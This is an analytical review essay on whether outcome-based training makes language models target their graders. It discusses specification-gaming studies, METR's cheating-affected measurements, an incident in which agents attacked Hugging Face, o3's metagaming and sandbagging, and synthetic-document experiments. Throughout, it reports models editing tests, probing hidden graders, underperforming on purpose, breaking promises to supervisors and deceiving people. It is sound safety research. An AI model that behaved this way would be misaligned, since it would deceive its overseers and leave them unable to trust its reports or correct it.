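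The benchmark's prompts did not forbid reading other files, so some models may have treated it as allowed. In a separate experiment, forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under this sort of pressure. This is weak evidence against the idea that models cheat to stay in use, unless they treated the threat as false.

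More reasoning might reduce cheating if it is a reflex and increase it if it is a deliberate strategy. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested six models in eight settings, some of which involved code. All six cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning turned off as at any other reasoning level. The overall trend slightly favours deliberate cheating, but the Claude result looks more like a reflex that a little reasoning suppresses.

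### Longer tasks and the Hugging Face incident

Cheating can be common enough to make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

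| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Every attempt at several of the longer tasks involved cheating, so excluding the cheating left no data for those tasks. Using a submission to learn about the tests before trying again is also unlikely to be incompetence, because it helps only an agent that will use the information later. But METR thinks the wording of its prompts may affect how often models cheat, and its evaluation was not designed to distinguish a learned strategy from a flexible one.

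The most sustained case came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended. These agents could already produce the answers the scorer would look for, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had included no such check.

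If the agents had been following a habit of submitting the right answer, they would have stopped at that point. Instead, they spent days on one approach after another, all aimed at the verdict they expected. Feedback from the real scorer cannot have taught them to prepare for this check, because the check did not exist. They were acting on a false belief about the grader, so their behaviour is much better evidence of an outcome target than a single edited test is.

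However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others, so they were not simply pursuing their own scores. An agent that thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway had little to lose, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general willingness to help other agents. Their account of the agents' motives relies partly on what the agents wrote, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Since this was an incident and not an experiment, there was no comparison group, and nobody knows what the same models would have done before outcome-based training.

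### Could the models have learned to cheat from people?

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the game without any encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. All these models have read about cheating, so that alone does not seem to explain why the reasoning models cheated more readily than models with little outcome-based training.

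This suggests that outcome-based training makes models cheat by default, rather than only making them able to cheat. But the four models come from three companies and differ in much besides their training. The instruction to win also doesn't specify which means are permitted, so the models may have cheated because the task was ambiguous. Inability is unlikely to explain why the non-reasoning models didn't cheat at first, since they hacked the game once they had a reason to. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a separate test that adapted the chess task and one of METR's, also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models do not always cheat more.

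Reasoning models don't always cheat by default. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) tested models on noughts and crosses, where they could edit the game's files instead of making a move. With two neutral prompts, o1 made only legal moves. When the prompt encouraged creativity, 63% of its actions were edits to the files. A model that chose its actions mainly to win would not need this encouragement, so the instructions explain much of the cheating here. They may have signalled that editing the files was allowed, or led the model to write as a more mischievous character would.

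The table sets out how far each design excludes the rival explanations.

| Study or incident | Fixed trick | Copied from people | Ambiguous instructions | Incompetence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 report | No | No | Largely, because cheating survived explicit requests | Largely |
| Zhong and colleagues | Partly, for models with varied methods | No | Largely, though agents had no easy way to stop | Largely, in the conflicting version |
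| Roth and colleagues | Partly, because rates rose with difficulty | No | Partly, when the prompt forbade hacking | Largely, because models repeated the hack |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | No | Partly, by comparing kinds of model | No | Largely |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | No | No | Partly | Largely |
| Hugging Face incident | Largely, because agents kept changing approach | No | Largely, because agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Largely |

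The evidence in the copying column is the weakest. None of these studies measured how likely a base model is to take the same actions, and only the chess study compared models that had a lot of outcome-based training with models that had little or none.

### The same model before and after training

Few studies compare a model with its own earlier version. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did so for four pairs of openly available models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In each pair, developers had made the later model by training the earlier one with reinforcement learning on reasoning. All four later models cheated more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest for a model whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

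Two of the settings had controls that help rule out incompetence. In one, a customer-service agent was supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured how much more often it left the link out for angry customers than for friendly ones. A forgetful agent would leave it out equally often for both. In the other, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a rival assistant, and the researchers compared this with how it treated a message recommending a replacement for a different product. Neither control rules out copying human behavior, because human staff also avoid asking angry customers for ratings.

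Across the four pairs, cheating rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training had included a lot of mathematics and code, so learned tricks would produce a larger rise in coding. The smaller rise elsewhere suggests that something more general also carried over. This could be an aim, but it could also be greater competence, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the cheating came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it produced. Some of the later models had also received other kinds of training.

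Even without these complications, a rise in cheating would not show that the model had a new target. In the free-delivery bug example, reweighting old behaviour alone made edited tests nine times as common, a larger increase than in any of the four pairs. Shortcuts can also arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero describes a system that was trained on labelled chest scans to diagnose pneumonia and learned to detect which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases.

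Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of the same instruction-tuned models on the same kinds of problem, with and without a loophole in the task or the grader. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer to each mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's identification number. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this loophole learned to copy the number, and it failed when the researchers removed the number or replaced it with a wrong one. The copy trained without the loophole did not depend on the number. Since the two copies started out the same, this shows that the reward caused the cheating, but not whether the model was planning for the grader's verdict, because a simple habit of copying the number would have worked every time in training.

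In another version, Wang and colleagues used outcome-based training with a grader that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. Some of the models worked through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. No mathematician would write this, so the models can't have copied it from people, and the intact working makes incompetence an unlikely cause. But it is also the clearest case of a fixed trick, because adding the sign succeeded whatever the problem was. The models kept writing out solutions that no longer affected their reward. They never saw the grader's rule, and they could have learned to add the sign without representing the grader at all.

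## What does the models' written reasoning show?

The model that learned to put a minus sign in front of its answers may never have represented its grader. If it had written about the grader before acting, that would be more direct evidence of such a representation. Reasoning models often write such thoughts in their chains of thought, and researchers can compare what the same model writes at different stages of training.

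Højmark and colleagues collected examples from two companies. Early in training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored its output accordingly. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training added irrelevant text-processing code because a hidden file called grader.py checked for it.

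The researchers picked the o3 example by hand, but they also measured how common this behaviour was. On tests designed to bring it out, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of the transcripts therefore contain such an action without written reasoning about the grader.

How often a model admits to a hack can also change without any change in how often it hacks. Højmark and colleagues, citing *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) by Baker and colleagues, note that reward hacking is common when companies train models on code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model earned reward for passing a visible set of tests. It could either repair the code or write a lookup table containing the answers to those tests. It soon passed nearly all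 the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%, while lookup tables became more common. The researchers then changed the training so that the model's answers depended more on its written reasoning. The model still hacked, but its reasoning now revealed the hack. If a model mentions graders more often, it could therefore be thinking about them more, or it could have begun to write down thoughts it already had.

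### How o3 began to write about graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this reasoning develops. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. The released o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of its alignment, that is, of whether it would behave as its developers intended. To find out where these remarks came from, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used to make o3 more capable, which came before any safety training.

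They compared *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training, on two sets of evaluations. The alignment evaluations gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log. The capability evaluations were hard engineering tasks. An automated monitor read the chains of thought and counted two things: responses in which the model wrote that it was facing an alignment test, and metagaming, the broader category of reasoning about grading or oversight. The share of responses mentioning an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations, although the model had not trained on such tasks, and stayed at zero on the capability evaluations. Metagaming rose on both.

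One task required a software change that was impossible to make. The late checkpoint wrote about whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround. In another scenario, the model filled in a private survey that would determine what it could do in a later deployment. It then had to give a copy to a safety board that would refuse upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. The model wrote that it had to decide "what to answer to board to maximize final reward".

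Longer reasoning does not explain the whole increase in such remarks. On the task about falsifying a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

How much the model wrote about being evaluated also depended on what it stood to gain or lose. In one task, it learned that it was in an evaluation and that developers would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold. This gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Over the course of training, it wrote more and more about being evaluated. In a second version of the task, a score below the threshold blocked deployment, and there was no such increase. If the increase were only a verbal habit, it would probably have appeared in both versions.

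Schoen and Nitishinskaya also asked the model to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. It did not get significantly better at this over the same period. Training may have made it more likely to mention evaluations without making it better at recognising them.

The model rarely used the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in training. Later it used them more, and more often to mean something outside the scenario that was observing or scoring it. The researchers had to read many transcripts to spot these terms, and a search for "grader" would have missed some of the metagaming. The model also used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" on these tasks, as a loose term connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

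Besides writing about graders, the model searched its environment for one that it assumed was there. Højmark and colleagues found that early and late checkpoints both opened grading scripts or searched for them, in up to a third of samples on the tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. These searches suggest more strongly than written remarks do that the model was using the idea of a grader to choose its actions. But programmers also read test files before they start work, so the searches alone don't rule out imitation.

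The observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments during this period, so the model probably didn't learn to write about graders mainly because doing so helped it cheat. Writing about graders may have helped in legitimate ways, for example by reminding the model to handle cases that hidden tests would cover. On the survey task, the rate of misconduct went up and down but ended close to where it started, even though the model reasoned about oversight much more.

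Models trained on insecure code sometimes write like villains, so the researchers also checked whether o3 had taken on a malicious persona. They found no case of this, which makes it less likely that the new reasoning came from imitating one, though the model could still have been imitating a student who worries about marks.

### A before-and-after comparison without a control

Unlike the models in the chess experiment, the early and late checkpoints came from one training run, and they were tested on the same evaluations. They differed mainly in the amount of reinforcement learning, so something in the additional training probably caused the rise in metagaming.

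It is harder to say what caused the increase in metagaming. The comparison covers only part of o3's reinforcement learning, so the early checkpoint was not a base model. There was also no control run that used imitation instead of rewards. Researchers could create one by giving a copy of the early checkpoint the same amount of training in predicting people's solutions to the same tasks. Coding tasks often contain tests and scoring scripts, and a model might learn to write about graders just from reading this code. If the copy began to metagame as much as o3 did, the rewards would not be needed to explain the increase.

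A copy trained with random rewards would also be useful, because mentions of graders might become more common even under those rewards, as Python code did in the Qwen model that Shao and colleagues trained.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased during more recent training runs. Reasoning about reward increased again when developers gave safety-trained models more capability training, though the researchers did not study this case in depth. The repeated increases make it unlikely that the o3 result was a fluke, but they don't separate the effect of rewards from the effect of the tasks.

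### After safety training and in everyday use

o3 went through further training, including alignment training, between the late checkpoint and its release. The effect on metagaming varied widely between tasks. On the impossible coding task, the metagaming rate fell slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers suggest that a model can get through alignment training by revising its beliefs about what developers reward, which may be easier than adopting the motives the developers intended.

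On the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write about the grader. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell these explanations apart when it published the results.

On the sandbagging task, by contrast, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The released model seemed to do badly on purpose at least partly because of what a high score would mean for its deployment or its capabilities, and the behaviour persisted through many changes to the scenario. If so, the model aimed some of its planning at effects beyond the task. But the increase came after the capability training, so it can't show that rewarding task results alone produced this aim.

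Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. A monitor flagged and a person confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates are not comparable, and neither includes metagaming that the monitor missed. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about the same o3 run, guessed that the rates would have been higher in similar traffic from around the time of o3. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment.

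These low rates may partly reflect the kinds of tasks people request. In an online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of the researchers said that the late checkpoint's reasoning was often just as "obsessed" with the grader during routine jobs such as fixing bugs, but that it hardly ever reasoned this way about very simple coding tasks or in single-turn chats.

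The model also rarely reasoned about grading in a scenario where the user explicitly permitted an action that would otherwise be worrying. Of about 100 versions of that scenario, only one produced extensive reasoning about grading, and in it the user asked for a convincing phishing email for a training course. The researcher's informal explanation is that the model reasons about oversight where doing so would have helped during capability training. On this account, the model can follow instructions when a user has clearly permitted an action, but with the phishing email it was less obvious what a grader would want.

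### Can the written reasons be trusted?

A model's chain of thought can leave out what determined its answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and when the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to state what had driven their answers, and the rate of faithful reasoning was as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

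Reasoning models' written reasoning seems to be more faithful than that of other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison tested only hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion but adds that reasoning models often hack rewards without writing that they intend to.

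*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for particular words can mislead. The paper tested this on small non-reasoning models, so the argument may apply differently to o3. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, are more sceptical, arguing that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation.

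Because of these omissions, a model's failure to mention a grader is only weak evidence that it isn't planning to satisfy one. Researchers have found internal signs of grader awareness in models that wrote nothing about it. The drop to 2.7% on the log task is therefore hard to interpret.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model may write about graders without using those thoughts to choose what it does. Outcome-based training can change how a model writes even when the reward depends only on the final answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) demonstrates this with Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 256 questions and rewarded only correct final answers. A single training step moved the model towards its thinking mode. Remarks about graders could become more common in the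 same way if they tended to appear in successful responses.

Some of what reasoning models write is unreadable. The late stages of o3's training produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about chains of thought, attributed this to gradual drift, since nothing in training rewarded o3 for writing like a person. Illegible text may still help a model reach its answer. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* tested 14 models and found that accuracy fell sharply when a model had only the legible parts of its reasoning. But among many responses to the same question, the less legible ones were not noticeably better or worse. A model may therefore use a word like "scoreboard" differently from a person, even in a sensible sentence.

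The o3 model's talk of evaluation increased in one version of the sandbagging task but not in the other, so the model must have been responding to something in the scenario. The talk could still be only a style if o3 learned which scenarios call for it without the talk affecting its decision.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model's chain of thought doesn't directly show the reasons for some of its misconduct. In one transcript from the sandbagging task, the model concluded that the developers were testing whether it was cunning enough to fail on purpose. It then raised the possibility that they could not tell a cunning model from an incompetent one. It reasoned that they would expect ChatGPT to do well, so a low score would count as a sign of cunning, and it gave wrong answers. When the researchers varied the scenario, it wasn't clear that this apparent plan to impress a grader had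 caused the behaviour.

In the log task, the model was told that its only goal was to keep a water treatment plant running, which it could do only by deceiving people. Its reasoning contained several different justifications for deception. Sometimes it speculated that developers wanted examples of deception to train a deception detector. At other times it "remembered" being penalized for honesty on a similar task. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of the researchers compared extracting a single story from such a transcript to "reading tea leaves". He thought it more accurate to see the reasoning as a search through many possibilities, in which any given sentence may not express what the model believes.

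### Is metagaming just careful reading?

One critic of the concept of metagaming objects that it makes ordinary comprehension look like a fault. The critic argues that any capable language model will consider who might have written a prompt and why, in order to interpret it. Two people could send the same request for a program, one wanting the model to think about how they will assess the program and the other wanting it not to. What counts as part of "the scenario" depends on what the prompt's author had in mind, so a model can't work it out without thinking about the author, which may itself count as metagaming.

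The critic's main example is a transcript in which the late o3 checkpoint was shown a benchmark-style question and asked whether the question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". This phrase is ambiguous, and the critic had to look up the paper behind the test to work out which answer its authors wanted. The model had no web access, so it tried to remember the dataset, which seems a reasonable way to approach an unclear question.

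Schoen replied that he had included this transcript to show how tangled the reasoning could become, and that he should have explained this better. He pointed to clearer cases, in which the task does not mention monitoring or reward but the model's reasoning mentions them anyway. For example, a model may decide not to cheat because something might be watching its actions. He noted that the study describes metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself, but he agreed that the concept needs a more precise definition.

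Given this objection, the amount of metagaming is a poor measure of how far a model has shifted towards outcomes. A model might think about the grader to understand what the user wants, and then try to provide it. Under continued imitation, it might do the same to work out what kind of text should come next. Neither explanation accounts as easily for a model that understands a request and then ignores it. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The o3 checkpoint explicitly chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. A defender of the comprehension view could reply that whoever wrote the prompt must have included the grading data for a reason, and that the model was trying to guess that reason.

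## Does behaviour follow what the model believes is rewarded?

In the odd-number transcript, the o3 checkpoint wrote about the grader and then did what the grader rewarded. What it wrote may have had nothing to do with its choice, and reading more transcripts would not show whether it did. Researchers can test whether the model's belief about what the grader rewards affects its action by changing only that belief and seeing whether the action changes. Psychologists do the same when they change what a rat gets for pressing a lever. If the action changes to match the new belief, the belief helped to cause it, whether or not the model wrote it down.

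### A stray field in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple experiment in which the user asks for an even number, but a stray metadata field indicates a reward for odd ones. The researchers gave this task to an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capability training and to the released o3. How often the models followed the hint depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, but the late checkpoint followed it more often than the other two under every paraphrase.

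The researchers renamed the field to test whether the model would follow any conspicuous hint because it assumed someone had put it there for a reason. The model did not follow the hint when the field was named "cost" or "loss", but during training it increasingly followed the hint when the field was named "reward", "score" or "grade". The hint was equally conspicuous under each name, so conspicuousness does not explain the difference. The model also ignored the hint when the field was named "evaluation", which is harder to explain because an evaluation isn't obviously something to avoid.

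The late checkpoint followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. It decoded the hint entirely in its written reasoning. A simple reflex would not involve so much work, though a model trained on puzzles might decode any strange text it found.

Confusion about the instructions doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. The researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to do so, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. It also followed the hint when the prompt described an audit as almost certain. When the prompt warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model often reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

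That reaction exposes a weakness in the experiment, because a model may not believe its prompt. The researchers warn against assuming that a model will act as if odd numbers lead to shutdown just because the prompt says so. They interpret their results as measuring which reading of an ambiguous prompt the model leans towards.

### Why prompts give unstable answers

Højmark and colleagues found the same problem in a larger set of tests. They told o3 checkpoints in the prompt that the grader preferred one coding style and that another party preferred the opposite. Both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader's style, but the late one did not do so consistently more. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its advantage over OpenAI's leadership went from 50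 to 48. When they were in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint favoured the grader more than the late one did. Five other prompt-based tests, including one with odd and even numbers, also gave no consistent ranking. The trend in the toy environment is therefore less certain than it looks on its own.

The researchers' main explanation is that models recognise such prompts as tests. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. It would have given the same answer if it had cared only about users. GPT-5.5's results were especially unstable. With the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points against the two rivals, but after the researchers added a short string suggesting a hidden task, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in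 general, which would weaken its response to anything in a prompt.

Højmark and colleagues risk circular reasoning, because they distrust the prompt-based results partly for not showing the rise they expected. They acknowledge that the late checkpoint might be no more reward-seeking than the early one, but think this is less likely. Their alternative method therefore needs support from cases where the right answer is known in advance.

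### Teaching the belief instead

The alternative is *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of documents that present an invented fact as true, and the model being studied trains on them by predicting the next token, as in pre-training. One document is the script of a code-review video in which an engineer explains that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. Another is the transcript of a company meeting about how OpenAI supposedly insists on double quotation marks. The test prompt then contains no claim about the grader that the model might distrust. The researchers searched about 21,000 responses from the o3 checkpoints and found none in which the model said it suspected the information was fake, though a model could have doubts without writing them down.

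The results of planting a single belief would be hard to interpret. If a model learns that graders like list comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users want them, or the documents that planted the belief may have primed it to write them. In preliminary trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European Union law that required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and it wrote list comprehensions.

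To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues trained each copy of a model on two sets of documents of equal total length. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and an opposing authority $D$ prefers its opposite, written $\neg f$. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The opposing authority is the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. If $R$ is the share of responses with feature $f$, the *grader gap* is

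$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

The following table uses invented numbers to show how this works when $f$ is the use of double quotation marks and users are the opposing authority.

| Invented model | Double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't | Double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes double quotes whoever wants them | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
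| Follows users | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| Follows the grader | 75% | 35% | +40 points |

If reading about double quotes makes a model use them more, both copies should use them more, and the effect cancels out when the copies are compared. If the model inferred that users want what the grader wants, that wouldn't explain a positive gap either, because the documents state that users want the opposite.

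Percentage points are awkward when a rate is already near 0% or 100%, since it has little room to move. For averages across coding styles, the researchers therefore converted both rates to log-odds before subtracting. If $R_1$ is the first rate in the formula above and $R_2$ is the second, the gap becomes

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The invented grader-follower has a log-odds gap of $1.10-(-0.62)=1.72$. A nine-point rise adds 0.37 to the log-odds when it goes from 51% to 60%, but 2.40 when it goes from 90% to 99%.

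### The trend across o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, the same run in which metagaming rose. They used three coding style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. For each choice, they trained copies on six pairings of authorities in two directions, making 36 copies of every checkpoint. They tested each copy on 14 coding evaluations, with about 300 responses per evaluation.

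On average, the grader gap rose during training against all three opposing authorities. Given the data, the probability that it was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one was 1.000 to three decimal places in each case. In control pairings without the grader, the average gap stayed flat or changed much less. The corresponding probabilities were 0.623 for users against leadership, 0.835 for leadership against the law and 0.980 for users against the law, so the last of these gaps very probably changed too.

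The rise was uneven across evaluations. On short Python problems, the probability of an increase was at least 0.99 against every authority. On a set of coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, it was only 0.171 against users. In the evaluation most like the free-delivery bug, where an agent uses tools to work through programming exercises, the probabilities were between 0.598 and 0.806, which is weak evidence for a rise. The researchers suggest that this setting may prompt less reward-seeking, or that the models may recall the documents less often there.

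These probabilities account for the limited number of responses but not for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with an earlier version of the method, the rates differed by at most 4 to 6 points. But any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation could be larger. All four checkpoints also came from a single reinforcement learning run.

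Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because the gap also grew among responses of similar length. Better recall is harder to rule out, because later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while working, although every checkpoint could identify the grader's preference when asked directly. The researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and confused none. The average gap against each authority still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. However, this filter kept few early responses, at most 1.1% on each of ten evaluations.

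When the models mentioned the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. In many responses, they may therefore have considered only the grader's preference, rather than choosing it over the user's. That would still make their behaviour sensitive to the grader, but it would be less troubling than considering the user's preference and overriding it.

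### Keeping a promise

After testing quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues tested honesty, where the conflict was harder to miss. One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy read the reverse. In the test, an agent needed a file-editing tool to complete a coding task, but it could get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool.

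| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 responses, so sampling error cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made it keep the promise in most cases. We would expect this if the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

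In a transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against deception and considered admitting that it could not do the task. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It reasoned that the unit tests would fail, made the promise and used the tool anyway. This model appeared to weigh the leadership's authority against the grader's.

The documents described situations much like this one, so the result could partly reflect that resemblance. But the same trained copies showed the same pattern on a different task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The difference between beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

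### Models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues also used the method on models whose aims they had chosen, to check that it measures what it is meant to. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each copy favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, when the feature was list comprehensions, the grader-pleasing copy favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

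The result for the user-pleasing copy was less convincing, because the copy still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The original gpt-oss-120b leaned further towards the grader, so the method did detect that training had moved the copy towards users. The researchers attribute the remaining lean to weak training, not to a fault in the measurement.

Redwood Research provided a more independent check using two models it had trained by RLVR to pass unit tests, both of which had learned to edit the test files. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Each underlying rate came from about 1,000 responses. Redwood had the separate impression that the reward-hacking training affected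 gpt-oss-120b more strongly. Documents about OpenAI may also have been less relevant to Kimi, which is a Moonshot AI model.

A fixed trick of editing test files would not explain a change in how a model builds lists, and the documents did not mention the trick, so something broader must have carried over from the training. Each hacker and its comparison started as the same model, so this is good evidence that Redwood's training caused the increase. It does not isolate the effect of cheating, because there was no third version trained the same way with tests it could not edit. Ordinary outcome-based training might also have widened the gap.

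The grader-pleasing copy shows a large gap, although Højmark and colleagues made it without reinforcement learning. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning to make this look like the model's own wish, and trained a copy to predict the resulting text. Imitating a character who wants to please graders is therefore enough to produce a large gap. The measurement can detect that a model favours the grader, but not whether the preference came from outcome-based training or imitation.

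### Could the documents have changed the likely text?

A defender of the imitation hypothesis can also object that synthetic documents train a model to predict text, so they may change the text it predicts without making it want to please a grader. The researchers tried to avoid this by describing what authorities wanted and never showing AI models complying. But the documents do contain code, such as the code-review script in which the engineer repeatedly replaces loops with list comprehensions, and a model could learn to continue code in the same way.

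The opposing documents guard against the simplest version of this objection, because each copy of the model reads equal amounts of material in favour of each style. A general increase in the likelihood of list comprehensions should therefore largely cancel out, and it could not produce a large gap that consistently favours the grader.

A grader gap could still arise from text prediction alone, without any interest in approval. One copy's documents mention list comprehensions alongside graders and automated checks, and loops alongside users' tastes. The other copy's documents reverse the pairing. A short programming problem may resemble the grader context more than the user context, in which case text prediction would lead the first copy to write list comprehensions and the second to write loops. If reinforcement learning strengthens the model's association between coding problems and graded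 exercises, the gap would also grow during training, even though the documents stay the same.

Højmark and colleagues also considered whether graders are simply closer in meaning to programming than users or executives are. They proposed setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but had not run that test. The rise on tasks about matters such as falsified reports makes an explanation based only on programming less likely, though the researchers were still measuring coding style in those tasks. It would also help to remove all code from the documents and to apply the method to a base model. If a base model had a grader gap as large as the late checkpoint's, text prediction alone could explain the gap.

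The honesty results are harder to explain through associations between code and its surroundings, because the model had to break a promise it had made. The late checkpoint may still have been portraying a hypocrite, though. Researchers could test this by checking how it behaves when it believes nobody is grading it.

### Planning and the purpose of approval

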